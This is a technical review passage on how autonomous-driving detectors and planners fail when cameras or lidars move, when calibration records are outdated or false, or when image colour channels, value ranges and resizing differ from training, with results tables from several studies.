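Neither of Cho and colleagues' tests includes models trained with sensors in the new positions. Embacher and colleagues tested such models using CamShift, a dataset they recorded in the CARLA simulator for detectors, the networks that find other road users and estimate where they are. They fixed two sets of six cameras to the same simulated vehicle and recorded with both at once, so the traffic, weather and objects were identical. The first set was positioned as it would be on an SUV. The second set imitated a subcompact car, with all the cameras 50 cm lower, the front and rear ones 90 cm closer together, and the left and right ones 20 cm closer. The dataset has 700 training scenes and 150 test scenes, which are set in different simulated towns.

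The table gives detection results on the small car's cameras. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects and reports fewer false ones. The last column gives the average position error of the objects found, first for the detector trained on the small car and then for the one trained on the SUV.

| Detector | Trained on the small car | Trained on the SUV | Position error |
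|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 0.45 m, 0.61 m |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 0.49 m, 0.62 m |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 0.62 m, 1.05 m |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 0.67 m, 0.89 m |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 0.74 m, 1.25 m |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 0.61 m, 1.22 m |

Detectors trained and tested with the camera in the same position scored 3.4 points lower on the small car than on the SUV, mostly because nearby vehicles block more of the view from a low camera. Testing detectors in a different position from the one they were trained in lowered scores by 19.6 points on average, almost six times as much. Scores fell about as much when a detector was moved up from the small car to the SUV as when it was moved down, so the better view from the SUV did not make up for the unfamiliar position.

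Embacher and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors to how each one matches pixels to locations. BEVFormer lays a grid over the ground around the car and uses the extrinsics to look up the spot in the images that matches each cell. The grid stays the same wherever the cameras are. DETR3D and PETR instead start from a list of possible objects and adjust their positions in learned steps, whose size and direction seem to suit only the training cameras. PETR also attaches a 3D position, computed from the camera's geometry, to each part of the image. Its designers meant this to improve accuracy, but it tied the network more closely to one camera set.

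World4Drive does something similar to PETR. It computes a 3D position for each pixel and feeds it into the network. When Hashimoto and colleagues put the old extrinsics back into that step of their extended version, nearly all of the loss disappeared. In two separate studies, one of detection and one of planning, the largest losses came from models that give the network 3D positions that change with the camera. VAD uses a BEVFormer-style ground grid, which fits its small changes in L2 error. But it may also have made little use of its cameras on easy stretches of road, and the nuScenes scores can't separate these explanations.

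Smaller design choices also affect how much a model loses when cameras move. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced the part of World4Drive that estimates depth with a newer network, and the error with cameras 1 m higher rose from 1.06 to 4.58 m. When they also fed the newer network's internal features into the model, the error fell to 0.63 m. Both changes left the error with unmoved cameras at about half a metre, so a developer who tested only with the original cameras would have missed these differences.

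A memory of earlier frames did not help in CamShift. StreamPETR, which has such a memory, lost an average of 37.3 points over both directions, compared with 32.7 for PETR without one. BEVFormer also lost slightly more than BEVFormer-S, its version without memory.

### Moved lidars

Much of the research on lidar position is about where to put the sensor before a model is trained. For example, *Influence of Camera-LiDAR Configuration on 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses information theory to study how arrangements of cameras and lidars affect detection. Such a study helps a manufacturer choose a position before collecting training data, but an owner whose roof rack has shifted has a different problem, because the model already exists. Stelzer and colleagues tested an existing model with its sensors in new positions, but they compared whole configurations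 of cameras and lidar, so their result does not show how much of the loss came from the lidar.

The most direct evidence about a displaced lidar comes from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), which altered the sensor data of a real Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. One alteration moved the whole point cloud as a rigid body, as wrong extrinsics would. On recorded data, the software still found 84% of the objects it had found in the unaltered cloud. On the street, the car failed at all three strengths of the alteration, colliding at the two lower ones and steering too little in a bend at the highest.

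Randomly deleting points from the cloud looked worse on the recording, where the software kept only 74% of its detections, but the car completed the route even at the highest deletion strength. This is probably because deleting points leaves the remaining obstacles in the right place, while shifting the cloud moves all of them, including the parked cars that the Passat had to steer around.

The lidar software in this test removed the ground points, grouped the remaining ones into objects by their distance from each other, and planned a path around them, using conventional programs rather than a learned driving policy. The result shows that a shifted point cloud can cause a crash even when most detections remain, but a trained network might fail at a different size of shift or in another way. Lambertenghi and colleagues also prepared a version that only rotated the cloud, but it took too long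 to compute for use in a moving car.

### Whether offline error predicts failure on the road

The shifted lidar was one of 72 alterations in the study, 41 for the camera and 31 for lidar. The camera alterations included noise, blur, weather effects and colour changes, but none moved or turned the camera. They are still useful for studying moved cameras because Lambertenghi and colleagues measured each alteration's effect twice where they could, first on a recording and then on the road, and could check whether the first measurement predicted the second.

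The camera policy was a small network that turned each image into a steering command. The researchers calculated how much each alteration changed the steering on a recording of 3,840 images. They then altered the live images while the network steered, starting at the highest of five strengths and reducing the strength if the run failed.

The rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. None of the five most harmful settings on the recording was among the five most harmful on the road. Simulated raindrops produced more than twice the average steering error of heavy image compression, but the car finished the route with the strongest raindrops and failed with the three strongest levels of compression. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, and two of the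 five most harmful settings were the same in both rankings.

This study is unusually valuable because it tested driving on a real street, but the camera network had trained on that same street. The 119 road tests also covered each setting only about once, so some of the mismatch between the rankings could be chance. The result still agrees with Wang and colleagues' comparison of seven driving models, in which open-loop L2 error was a poor guide to closed-loop scores. A table of open-loop errors can show that a model is sensitive to a moved camera, but it is much less reliable for deciding which of two moderately affected models is safer to drive.

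### Artefacts, easy roads and changed cities

The nuScenes tests used real images for the unmoved cameras and rendered images for the moved ones. Rendering blurs edges and removes detail, so part of each drop in score could come from the lower image quality.

CamShift gives an idea of how much of the loss can come from rendering alone. Embacher and colleagues trained detectors on images rendered from the SUV's camera positions and tested them on the original images. Five of the six detectors lost between 4 and 6 points compared with training on the originals. BEVDet fell from 44.2 to 24.6, although no camera had moved. It scored 25.6 after training on the small car's cameras, so for this detector a change in image quality lowered the score about as much as a change of vehicle. In the nuScenes test, models instead train on real images and receive rendered ones, so the loss from rendering may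 differ.

Rendering artefacts are a poor explanation for the largest loss on the nuScenes set. When Hashimoto and colleagues restored the old extrinsics but kept the same rendered images, their model's error was only 2 cm higher than on the real images. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also supports the use of rendered scenes. It reconstructed streets with similar methods and reports very close open-loop errors on real and rendered images for three driving policies. However, an open-loop replay needs only views from along the recorded drive, which are the easiest to render. The quality of other views depends on the shift. NVIDIA engineers, using an earlier rendering method, got their best images for changes in pitch and their worst for large changes in height. If the same holds for the nuScenes set, the scores for the two changes in height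 are the least certain.

Another weakness is that the driving in nuScenes is relatively simple, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They also found that models trained on it make too little use of their camera images. The open-loop losses may therefore be smaller than the same models would suffer at a busy junction. The paper also introduced a simple baseline, BEV-Planner, and a measure of whether a planned path stays on the road. The scores for moved cameras do not include that measure, though leaving the road is one of the likelier results of a wrong camera angle.

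Testing a model on a second dataset avoids rendered images but changes more than the cameras. In *Lagrange*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nuScenes-trained models on the Waymo Open Dataset without further training. They report L2 errors of 2.14 m for UniAD and 1.98 m for SparseDrive. Cho and colleagues list SparseDrive's error on nuScenes as 0.61 m. The cities, the roads and the habits of other drivers changed along with the cameras, so no one can tell how much of the difference is due to the cameras. Embacher and colleagues built CamShift in a simulator for this reason. They knew of no public dataset in which one real car had recorded the same streets with two complete camera sets at different heights.

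A closed-loop test on reconstructed real streets would avoid several of these problems. *Argus* (2026) names two recent benchmarks of this type, HUGSIM and AlpaSim, which render new camera images as the policy drives through a reconstructed scene. In principle, either could render them from a shifted camera at every step. But closed-loop benchmarks have faults of their own. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used set of difficult CARLA routes, and found problems in its protocol that can badly distort conclusions about comfort and driving behaviour. For example, earlier evaluations had found that models with better driving scores gave rougher rides, but the pattern disappeared when models were compared at the same speed. A moved camera that makes a policy drive more slowly could distort a comparison in the same way.

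## When the calibration record and the sensor disagree

In the nuScenes tests with shifted cameras, Hashimoto and colleagues gave their model the cameras' new positions together with the new images. Outside the laboratory, often only the images or only the recorded positions change. The damage depends on what the model uses the calibration record for.

### Where the record enters a model

Some models never receive a calibration record. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that draws the lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges around a car from six or seven cameras. The network receives no focal lengths, mounting positions or distances. Instead, it adds learned values to each patch of image features to mark the camera, row, column and time. Only the trained weights link a low row in the left-hand camera to a place on the road.

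Other models, such as BEVFormer, use the calibration record to look up the image spots that match each cell of a ground grid. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *NCGR* that a wrong angle in the record moves the calculated spot, so the cell collects features of something else. BEVFormer also samples neighbouring spots at learned distances, but it measures those distances from the wrong starting point. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, a one-degree yaw error moves the spot by 17.5 pixels. A car 1.8 m wide is 60 pixels wide in the image at 30 m and 18 at 100 m, so the spot for the middle of the car still lands on it at 30 m but misses it at 100 m.

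A third design supplies 3D positions to the network as an input. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *World4Drive*, calculate a position for each patch of the image, using the pixel-to-position formula introduced earlier:

p = R (K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ · D) + d

K holds the camera's intrinsics, and R and d are its rotation and position on the car. A separate pretrained network estimates D, the depth at the pixel in column u and row v, from the picture. The software turns p into a set of sine and cosine values, passes them through a small network and adds the result to the image features.

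Suppose a forward-facing camera sits 1.7 m ahead of the car's origin, and one of its pixels shows flat road at a depth of 20 m. The formula puts that piece of road 21.7 m ahead of the origin. If the camera moves 1 m forward at the same height and angle, the pixel still shows road at a depth of 20 m, but that road is now 22.7 m ahead of the origin. The old record still gives 21.7 m, which is wrong by a metre but is the value the network received for this pixel throughout training.

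### An outdated record that improved the plan

In their extended version of World4Drive, Hashimoto and colleagues estimated depth with DA3, a large pretrained network that combines several views and takes the cameras' intrinsics and extrinsics as input. They kept DA3's weights fixed and trained the rest of the model on nuScenes, which has only one camera arrangement.

To find out why the model failed with the cameras 1 m further forward, they reran it on the same images with the old extrinsics back in the position formula, first for some cameras and then for all six.

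| Cameras with their old extrinsics | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.61 m | 5.21% |
| Front and rear | 5.62 m | 4.81% |
| Four side cameras | 1.30 m | 0.30% |
| All six | 0.51 m | 0.29% |

With unmoved cameras, the error was 0.49 m and the collision rate was 0.32%, so using the old extrinsics removed almost all of the loss in performance. For scale, a plan that is 3 to 5 m/s too fast or too slow throughout would have an average error of about 6.61 m.

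Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar position values caused the damage. Their experiment is good evidence for this because all four runs used the same images and differed only in the extrinsics in the formula.

They do not explain why the side cameras mattered so much more than the front and rear ones. Part of the reason may be that there are four side cameras and only two others. Geometry may also matter. A front camera's forward coordinates range from a few metres to far down the road, so a one-metre shift usually still gives a value seen in training. If a camera points straight out to the side, the forward coordinate at the centre of its image always equals the camera's own, whatever the depth, so the same shift produces a value that never occurred in training. The side cameras on the nuScenes car point diagonally, which would weaken this effect but not remove it.

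### Would the outdated record help on the road?

In the experiment, DA3 used the correct extrinsics and only the position formula used the old ones. In a real car with an outdated calibration file, both would probably use the old ones. All six cameras had moved together, so the old file would still give the right spacing between them, and DA3 might still have worked. If a knock moved just one camera, the spacing in the file would be wrong too.

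It is also unclear whether the planner receives ego status, such as the car's speed, which could let it score well by extrapolating. Hashimoto and colleagues list only images and the camera configuration as inputs. The supplement to *World4Drive* (2025) describes only images as inputs for nuScenes, though it includes speed and acceleration for another benchmark, NAVSIM. *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2024), which introduced the model that World4Drive uses as its baseline, states that its nuScenes results use no historical ego status. The planner therefore probably doesn't receive the car's speed directly.

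The driving model may receive the speed indirectly. DA3 takes several frames at once, and Hashimoto and colleagues convert the camera positions of the earlier frames to the car's current coordinates. If a camera was 5 m further back half a second ago, the car is travelling at about 10 m/s. The driving model uses DA3's internal features, so this information could reach the planner, and using the old extrinsics in the position formula would not remove it. Some of the 0.51 m result may therefore come from extrapolating the car's motion. Running the model on blank images would help to settle this. If the error stayed near half a metre, that would mean the images contributed little.

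A low L2 error does not guarantee good driving. The camera-free AD-MLP has a low L2 error on nuScenes, but when Cho and colleagues let it drive in CARLA, it completed 33% of the route and had a driving score of 13.6 out of 100.

Nearby obstacles are a more serious problem for the outdated record. With the cameras 1 m further forward, the old extrinsics place everything 1 m too far back. A stopped car 5 m ahead appears to be 4 m away, which makes the policy more cautious. But a motorcyclist 3 m behind the rear bumper also appears to be 4 m away, which is dangerous before a lane change. If the cameras had moved backward, the gap in front would seem too long. The collision rate of 0.29% is weak evidence that these errors are harmless, because the human driver had kept the car clear of other road users before every recorded frame.

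Hashimoto and colleagues did not test the outdated record in closed loop, and they tried it only for the forward shift, which is probably one of the mildest cases. A constant error of a metre along the road might make the car brake or turn a little early, but it doesn't keep pushing the car towards the edge of its lane. An outdated yaw angle could do that, and the sideways error it causes grows with distance.

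### A false record with unmoved cameras

Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues tested the opposite mistake. They kept the images unchanged and added random errors to every camera's rotation or position in the calibration record. They compared MapLightning with a method that uses the record to project image features onto a ground grid. The scores are mean average precision on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. The last two columns are for the largest errors tested.

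| Method and dataset | Correct record | Wrong rotation | Wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground grid, nuScenes | 26.7 | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| Ground grid, Argoverse 2 | 53.1 | 28.4 | 23.5 |
| MapLightning, nuScenes | 35.3 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| MapLightning, Argoverse 2 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

The grid method lost more than half its score in three of the four cases and 47% in the other. MapLightning lost nothing, because the network never receives the file that was changed, so the change couldn't affect its output. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues describe the network as robust to errors in the extrinsics. That is true of errors in the record, but the test doesn't measure how the network performs when a camera has really moved. A moved camera would give MapLightning an unfamiliar view, and correcting the record couldn't help it.

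More surprisingly, the network did not need the calibration record to be accurate. When both methods used a single frame, MapLightning scored 30.1 on nuScenes and the grid method scored 26.7. A network can learn the cameras' geometry from examples, as long as the cameras stay where they were in training.

Pan and colleagues ran a similar test on detectors, with false records for five cameras. BEVFormer's overall detection score was 28.0%. CAPE, which describes positions relative to each camera rather than to the car, scored 33.2%. A version of BEVFormer that Pan and colleagues had trained to correct false records scored 39.7%. Part of this version estimates from the image features how far to trust each camera's record. But the images are the same whether the record is right or wrong, so the estimate can't identify which records are false. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it mostly reflects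 the errors used in training.

In cars that combine cameras with lidar, a wrong calibration record also makes the two sensors' data inconsistent. Song, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *GraphBEV++* that errors in the extrinsics between the sensors attach image features to the wrong depths, and that these mistakes add up until the camera's map of the scene no longer matches the lidar's. They warn that this can disrupt planning as well as detection, and that most work on end-to-end driving ignores it.

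Hashimoto and colleagues' explanation also leads to a prediction that they did not test. Suppose the cameras are where they were in training, but someone enters their positions in the file as 1 m too far forward. The formula then produces nearly the same unfamiliar values as in the run with the 6.61 m error. If those values caused the failure, this typing mistake alone could ruin the car's plan.

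Training a model on many camera positions does not necessarily protect it from errors in the calibration record. VR-Drive's training views all came with matching extrinsics, and Cho and colleagues list its dependence on accurate calibration as a limitation.

### Jitter and lasting offsets

The errors in the MapLightning test were random and averaged zero. A camera shaking on its bracket produces errors of this kind, but a camera refitted at the wrong angle has the same error in every frame. *RECO* (Du, He and Lu, 2026) tested both kinds of error on fixed roadside cameras. A passing lorry can shake such a camera for a moment, while heat, bending of the structure or remounting can turn it permanently.

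The researchers trained several detectors with random yaw errors that averaged zero and had a scale of 0.5, presumably in degrees, then tested them with errors of the same scale but a different average. The table gives average precision for cars, out of 100.

| Average yaw error | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVHeight | 18.0 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 51.4 | 10.3 |
| RECO | 49.3 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 44.4 |

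BEVHeight is an existing detector for roadside cameras. Training with jitter prepared it for more jitter, but not for a large lasting offset. The scoring rule makes the drop in its score steeper, because a detection counts only if the predicted and true boxes share at least half of the volume they cover together. For a car 1.8 m wide that points along the line of sight, a sideways error of 0.6 m is enough to fail. A yaw error of half a degree causes that error at 69 m, and a yaw error of 2 degrees does so at 17 m.

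RECO uses the image and the calibration record to estimate corrections to the extrinsics. It applies one correction to near objects and another to far ones, because errors in the camera's position matter most at short range and errors in its angle matter most at long range. The corrections helped greatly with yaw errors but less consistently with height errors. When the average height error was −1, RECO's score fell from 72.6 to 37.4, below the 42.5 scored by another detector, BEVHeight++.

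These detectors process one image at a time, so how long an error lasts does not affect them. The lasting offsets did more damage because they were larger, up to four times the scale of the training errors.

Duration becomes important when a car steers by the output. The earlier calculation of lane drift assumed a constant push of 2 cm at every planning step. Now let the push vary at random from step to step, with an average of zero and a typical size s. If k is the fraction that the policy corrects, the typical offset is

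s / √(2k − k²)

For s = 2 cm and k = 0.1, jitter produces a typical offset of 4.6 cm, while a constant error produces 20 cm. If the policy corrects only a hundredth of its offset (k = 0.01), these rise to 14 cm and 2 m. A small constant error can therefore be worse for a driving policy than jitter several times its size, so detection scores under random noise are a poor guide to how a badly refitted camera would affect driving.

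### Which models are exposed to which fault

The table compares the ways of using the calibration record across the three situations in which the record and the training configuration can differ. It includes systems such as openpilot, which use the record to warp the image before the network receives it.

| Use of the record | Camera moved, record updated | Camera moved, record outdated | Camera unmoved, record false |
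|---|---|---|---|
| None (MapLightning) | Exposed, and the update has no effect | Exposed to the same degree | Immune |
| Fills a ground grid (BEVFormer, VAD) | Partly protected | Exposed | Exposed |
| Supplies positions as input (World4Drive) | Exposed, severely for some shifts | Small loss in one open-loop test | Probably exposed |
| Warps the picture (openpilot) | Mostly protected against rotation, less against a new position | Exposed | Exposed |

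The middle column describes an ordinary windscreen repair without recalibration, but it has the weakest evidence. Most of its entries follow from how the models work rather than from driving tests. The one measured result comes from recorded drives in which all six cameras had moved forward together, whereas a repair is more likely to turn a single camera by a degree or two.

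## Swapped colour channels and other changes of data format

A model can receive pixels in a different format from its training data even when every camera is in place and the calibration record is accurate. The best-known case is an image with its red and blue values swapped.

### Two channel orders

The order of a pixel's red, green and blue values is only a convention. OpenCV, a widely used library for loading and editing images, uses blue, green, red (BGR) for legacy reasons, as Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues explain in *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018). Caffe and Caffe2, two older programs for running neural networks, also use BGR, while TensorFlow and PyTorch use RGB. A project that loads images with OpenCV and runs its network in PyTorch therefore needs to convert them from BGR to RGB.

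The code in *End To End Learning*, an online guide to building a driving model, extracts camera frames from recorded data and uses a single line to reverse their channels from BGR to RGB before saving them. If another programmer reverses the channels again later, the frames return to BGR, and a shape check can't detect the change.

Developers often write the training program and the driving program separately, so the two can differ. In *My Self Driving Car on a difficult track at speed* (2017), johnflux, who built a self-driving car in a simulator, shows a training picture with wrong colours as a warning and advises converting everything to YUV straight away in both programs. Looking at a few pictures after preprocessing also helps, as long as they contain something with a familiar colour, because a wet road under a grey sky looks almost the same in either channel order.

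### What a swap does to the picture

The television standard BT.601 gives the usual formula for the brightness Y of a pixel:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

If red and blue change places, R and B swap weights, and the brightness changes by

0.299(B − R) + 0.114(R − B) = 0.185(B − R)

Swapping red and blue doesn't change the brightness of a grey pixel, because its red and blue values are equal. On a scale from 0 to 255, pure red falls from 76 to 29 and pure blue rises from 29 to 76. The table applies the formula to plausible colours for things on and around a road, but real values vary with the light and the camera.

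| Object | Correct R, G, B | Colour after the swap | Brightness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey road | 110, 112, 115 | Grey | 112, 113 |
| White line | 230, 230, 230 | White | 230, 230 |
| Yellow line | 220, 180, 50 | Light blue | 177, 146 |
| Red traffic light or brake light | 230, 40, 30 | Blue | 96, 59 |
| Amber traffic light | 255, 180, 30 | Sky blue | 185, 144 |
| Green traffic light | 30, 220, 150 | Yellowish green | 155, 177 |
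| Stop sign | 180, 30, 40 | Dark blue | 76, 50 |
| Clear sky | 120, 170, 230 | Pale orange | 162, 182 |

Following a lane between white lines is the task least at risk, because the lines and the road change little and a policy can often steer by brightness alone. A yellow line remains visible, but its contrast with the road falls from 65 brightness levels to 33. In North America, yellow lines separate opposing traffic and white lines separate lanes in the same direction, so a policy that relies on this colour difference could misjudge which lanes it may use.

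Traffic lights are a more serious problem. Hue is a colour's position on a wheel with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Swapping the red and blue channels changes a hue of h to 240° − h but doesn't change the strength of the colour. The red light in the table moves from 3° to 237°, the amber one from 40° to 200°, and the green one from 158° to 82°, which is closer to the original amber.

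Some software identifies traffic lights directly from hue. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_classifier*, part of an open-source system for self-driving cars, uses a neural network by default but also offers a simpler classifier, which checks whether the lamp's hue, colour strength and brightness lie within set ranges for red, yellow and green. If those ranges are set around the usual hues, swapping the red and blue channels puts red and amber lights outside all of them and a bright blue shop sign inside the range for red.

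A neural network may also use the lamp's position. *TigAug* (2025) creates test images for traffic light detectors by swapping red and green, then turning the whole housing upside down so that the red lamp is still at the top or on the left. A network that has learned this layout could classify a blue lamp at the top as a stop signal, though this is not guaranteed.

Brake lights have no such layout. Drivers notice them because they become brighter, and the swap weakens that signal too. If an unlit lamp has red, green and blue values of 90, 20 and 20, switching it on raises its brightness by 55 levels in the correct image but only 31 in the swapped one. The swap probably affects recognition of stop signs less, since it doesn't change their eight-sided shape or white letters.

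### Training with BGR and switching to it later

A network that trains on BGR images from the start loses almost nothing. The first layer of an image network multiplies each channel by a weight and adds the results. For one pixel, that gives

i_r · w_r + i_g · w_g + i_b · w_b

where i is a channel's value and w its weight. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, point out that reordering the values and the weights together leaves the sum unchanged. Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before.

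This proves that an equally good set of weights exists for BGR images, but training might not find it. Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore trained four types of network with all six channel orders, on small pictures of objects, house numbers, fruit and digits. They found no significant change in the test loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The loss varied most for ResNet on the pictures of objects, and it varied nearly as much when they rotated or transposed all the images instead.

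Because of the same sum, a developer with an RGB network and BGR cameras can reorder the weights of the first layer and get exactly the same outputs without retraining. The main exception to the rule about training is a driving model that uses a network pretrained on RGB images and keeps that network's weights fixed. Training the rest of the model on BGR images doesn't change those weights, which still require RGB input.

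Swapping the channels after training is much more harmful. Dakkak and colleagues gave BGR images to six networks trained on RGB photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Inception-V3's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 67.4%, and one version of ResNet50 fell from 77.4% to 63.2%. All six lost between 11 and 14 percentage points. They still classified most pictures correctly, presumably from shapes and brightness. Errors should be most common for objects that people recognise by colour, such as lemons.

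These losses are of little use for predicting how a channel swap would affect driving. Few objects on the road are recognised mainly by colour, and lane lines are mostly white, which a swap leaves unchanged, but misreading one traffic light matters more than misnaming hundreds of photographs. No one appears to have published the same measurement for a complete driving policy.

The closest experiment to a channel swap removes colour. *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2022) simulates a camera without its colour filter by turning images grey with the BT.601 weights. It tests six car detectors on KITTI, a public set of street images. Average precision fell below 10% for the four detectors that use a single camera. The paper gives normal scores for three of these, which range from 87% to 89%. Of the two detectors that use a pair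 of cameras, one crashed. The other, with one of its two cameras altered, lost only 3% in finding cars in the image and 19% in locating them in space.

A loss that large is surprising, because a car in a grey photograph is still easy to recognise. The crash may be a sign that the grey files had one channel instead of three. If so, some of the loss could come from the file format rather than the missing colour. Also, none of the six detectors had trained with altered colours.

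Ceccarelli and Secci also tested a driving policy in CARLA that had trained with altered colours and used a front camera and the car's speed to plan. They repeated the same 150 routes with each of 17 faults. The five worst were black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens; grey images were not among them. But a run counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a collision, even if it ran a red light. The test would therefore rarely detect the mistake that missing colour is most likely to cause.

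A colour cast can lower a network's accuracy more than a change in brightness does. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, laid 27 semi-transparent colours over photographs and tested six networks. A black layer, which only darkens the picture, lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 85.8% to 82.7%, while a magenta layer lowered it to 49.3%. A driving camera with badly wrong white balance produces a similar cast, though usually a much weaker one.

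### A robot with swapped channels

In *Stretch 3 deep perception image red color missing*, Kristo_Kakkum describes an indoor robot whose detector could not properly find tennis balls or cardboard boxes. He had trained the detector himself to recognise boxes, plastic bottles and tennis balls, and it worked when he ran it on image files. The raw camera picture had all its colours, but the picture on the robot's display contained no red. No similar first-hand account from a road car has come to light.

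Another forum user traced the problem to a step that processed the image with OpenCV and left it in BGR. The channel swap would turn a yellow-green tennis ball turquoise and brown cardboard greyish blue. Kristo_Kakkum did not complain about the bottles, which fits this explanation if they were colourless. The other user asked him to check whether the repair had also restored the detections, but the thread ends there. The link between the swap and the missed objects is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

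The robot kept running, and its owner noticed the wrong colours because he could see its camera picture and knew that tennis balls aren't blue. The driver of a car usually can't see the input.

### Wrong value ranges

A mistake in the range of pixel values usually causes a worse failure than swapped channels. johnflux's network first calculates x/127.5 − 1, which converts pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1. If an earlier program has already divided the pixels by 255, the result runs only from −1 to −0.992, and the network receives an almost uniformly black picture. If a network trained on values up to 1 instead receives values up to 255, its activations become far larger than any in training.

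A quick trial on an empty, straight road could miss even a nearly black image. In simulated tests by Ceccarelli and Secci, some cars with completely black images reached their destination on straight roads because they kept going and nothing was in the way.

Some networks are immune. The version of ResNet that Dwarakanath and colleagues tested subtracts each picture's own average μ and divides by its own standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the values spread. Multiplying all pixels by a positive constant c then has no effect:

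(c·x − c·μ) / (c·σ) = (x − μ) / σ

Good documentation reduces the risk of a wrong range, but it can contain mistakes. The sample documentation for a traffic light detector in *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (2022) specifies an RGB image of 1280 by 840 pixels with whole-number values from 0 to 225, presumably a misprint for 255. A programmer who followed this and divided by 225 would give the network a value of 1.13 for white instead of 1.

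### Wrong averages and brightness curves

Most networks normalise each picture with fixed numbers calculated once from the training images, instead of the picture's own average. Using the wrong numbers produces a believable picture with the wrong brightness or contrast, which is harder to notice than a black one.

Autoware's traffic light classifier shows how this could happen. By default, it subtracts an average of 123.7 from the red channel and divides the result by 58.4. In the instructions for training a new classifier on Autoware's sample images, the numbers are 73.9 and 53.9. The instructions list settings to update afterwards, such as the file paths and the image size, but do not mention the averages by name. If a user keeps the defaults with the new classifier, a red value of 200 gives the network the same input that 144 gave in training, and black becomes darker than anything in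 the training images. The classifier would still return a colour and a confidence for every lamp.

The order of the averages matters too. Autoware lists 123.7 for red, 116.3 for green and 103.5 for blue, in that order. Reversing this list without reversing the image's channels makes every pixel about 20 levels too high in red and 20 levels too low in blue. This mistake also tints the grey road, which a channel swap would leave grey.

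A wrong brightness curve is another error that is easy to miss. Cameras measure light on a linear scale, and their processors usually brighten the dark tones before storing the picture. A common curve raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power of 1/2.2. If a software update sends linear images to a model trained on brightened ones, the grey road in the table falls from 112 to 42, while a white line falls only from 230 to 203. Lines become easier to see, but a dark car in the shade may merge with the road. Ceccarelli and Secci found that large changes of brightness drastically reduced detection. The one detector trained with random brightness changes performed slightly better than the other single-camera detectors.

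### YUV conversion, decoding and resizing

Many small differences arise because the car's computer is not the one that trained the model. *SysNoise* (2023) measures how much they reduce a model's performance. Programs that unpack JPEG images, for example, take different shortcuts in the calculation and produce slightly different pixels. Resizing methods also differ. The simplest copies the nearest pixel, while another averages the four surrounding ones.

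Converting images through YUV also adds small errors, mostly at the edges of objects. Many chips that decode video use a compact form of YUV with 12 bits per pixel instead of the usual 24 for RGB, so converting back to RGB does not restore exactly the same colours.

The table gives the points lost by three networks, each on its own score out of 100. ResNet-50 names objects in photographs, Faster R-CNN locates them, and DeepLabV3 labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on.

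| Change after training | ResNet-50 (76.4) | Faster R-CNN (37.4) | DeepLabV3 (78.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Resizing method, on average | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| Conversion through YUV | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 8-bit numbers in the network | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Enlargement method in the network | Not applicable | 1.66 | 3.06 |
| Rounding of layer sizes | 1.24 | 3.14 | 4.02 |
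| Calculation of box corners | Not applicable | 2.39 | Not applicable |
| All together | 3.95 | 10.67 | 4.51 |

For street scenes, the changes to the input barely reduce the model's performance. Running the network on a different chip or with a different program reduces it more, which looks like an input mismatch from outside but isn't one. An engineer who sees a model do worse in the car than on the training computer should therefore suspect both the input and the chip or program running the network.

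Some combinations also reduce accuracy by more than the average. A ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored 76.6% when tested with the same method and 72.1% with the worst alternative. Very small networks, of the kind that fit on a cheap chip, lost more accuracy, and one lost 9.3 points from the resizing mismatch alone. Choosing a resizing method at random for each step of training narrowed ResNet-50's scores to between 75.8% and 76.4% across six methods.

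A model such as openpilot's, which takes YUV images directly, can also receive its two colour channels in the wrong order. Red objects then look blue, much as they do when a BGR image is read as RGB, but the brightness channel stays correct. The swap would do less harm to a policy that relies mainly on brightness.

### Crops, mirror images and exchanged cameras

Inception-V3 expects the central 87.5% of each picture, enlarged to a fixed size. When Dakkak and colleagues skipped this step for their six networks, object recognition accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Driving depends more on position and size than object recognition does. In the earlier worked example, leaving out such a crop would shrink everything to 87.5% of its proper size, so a car 30 m away would seem to be 34 m away.

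Stretching an image to fit is also risky. The sample documentation for the traffic light detector tells users not to resize images, because doing so could distort the lamps' proportions.

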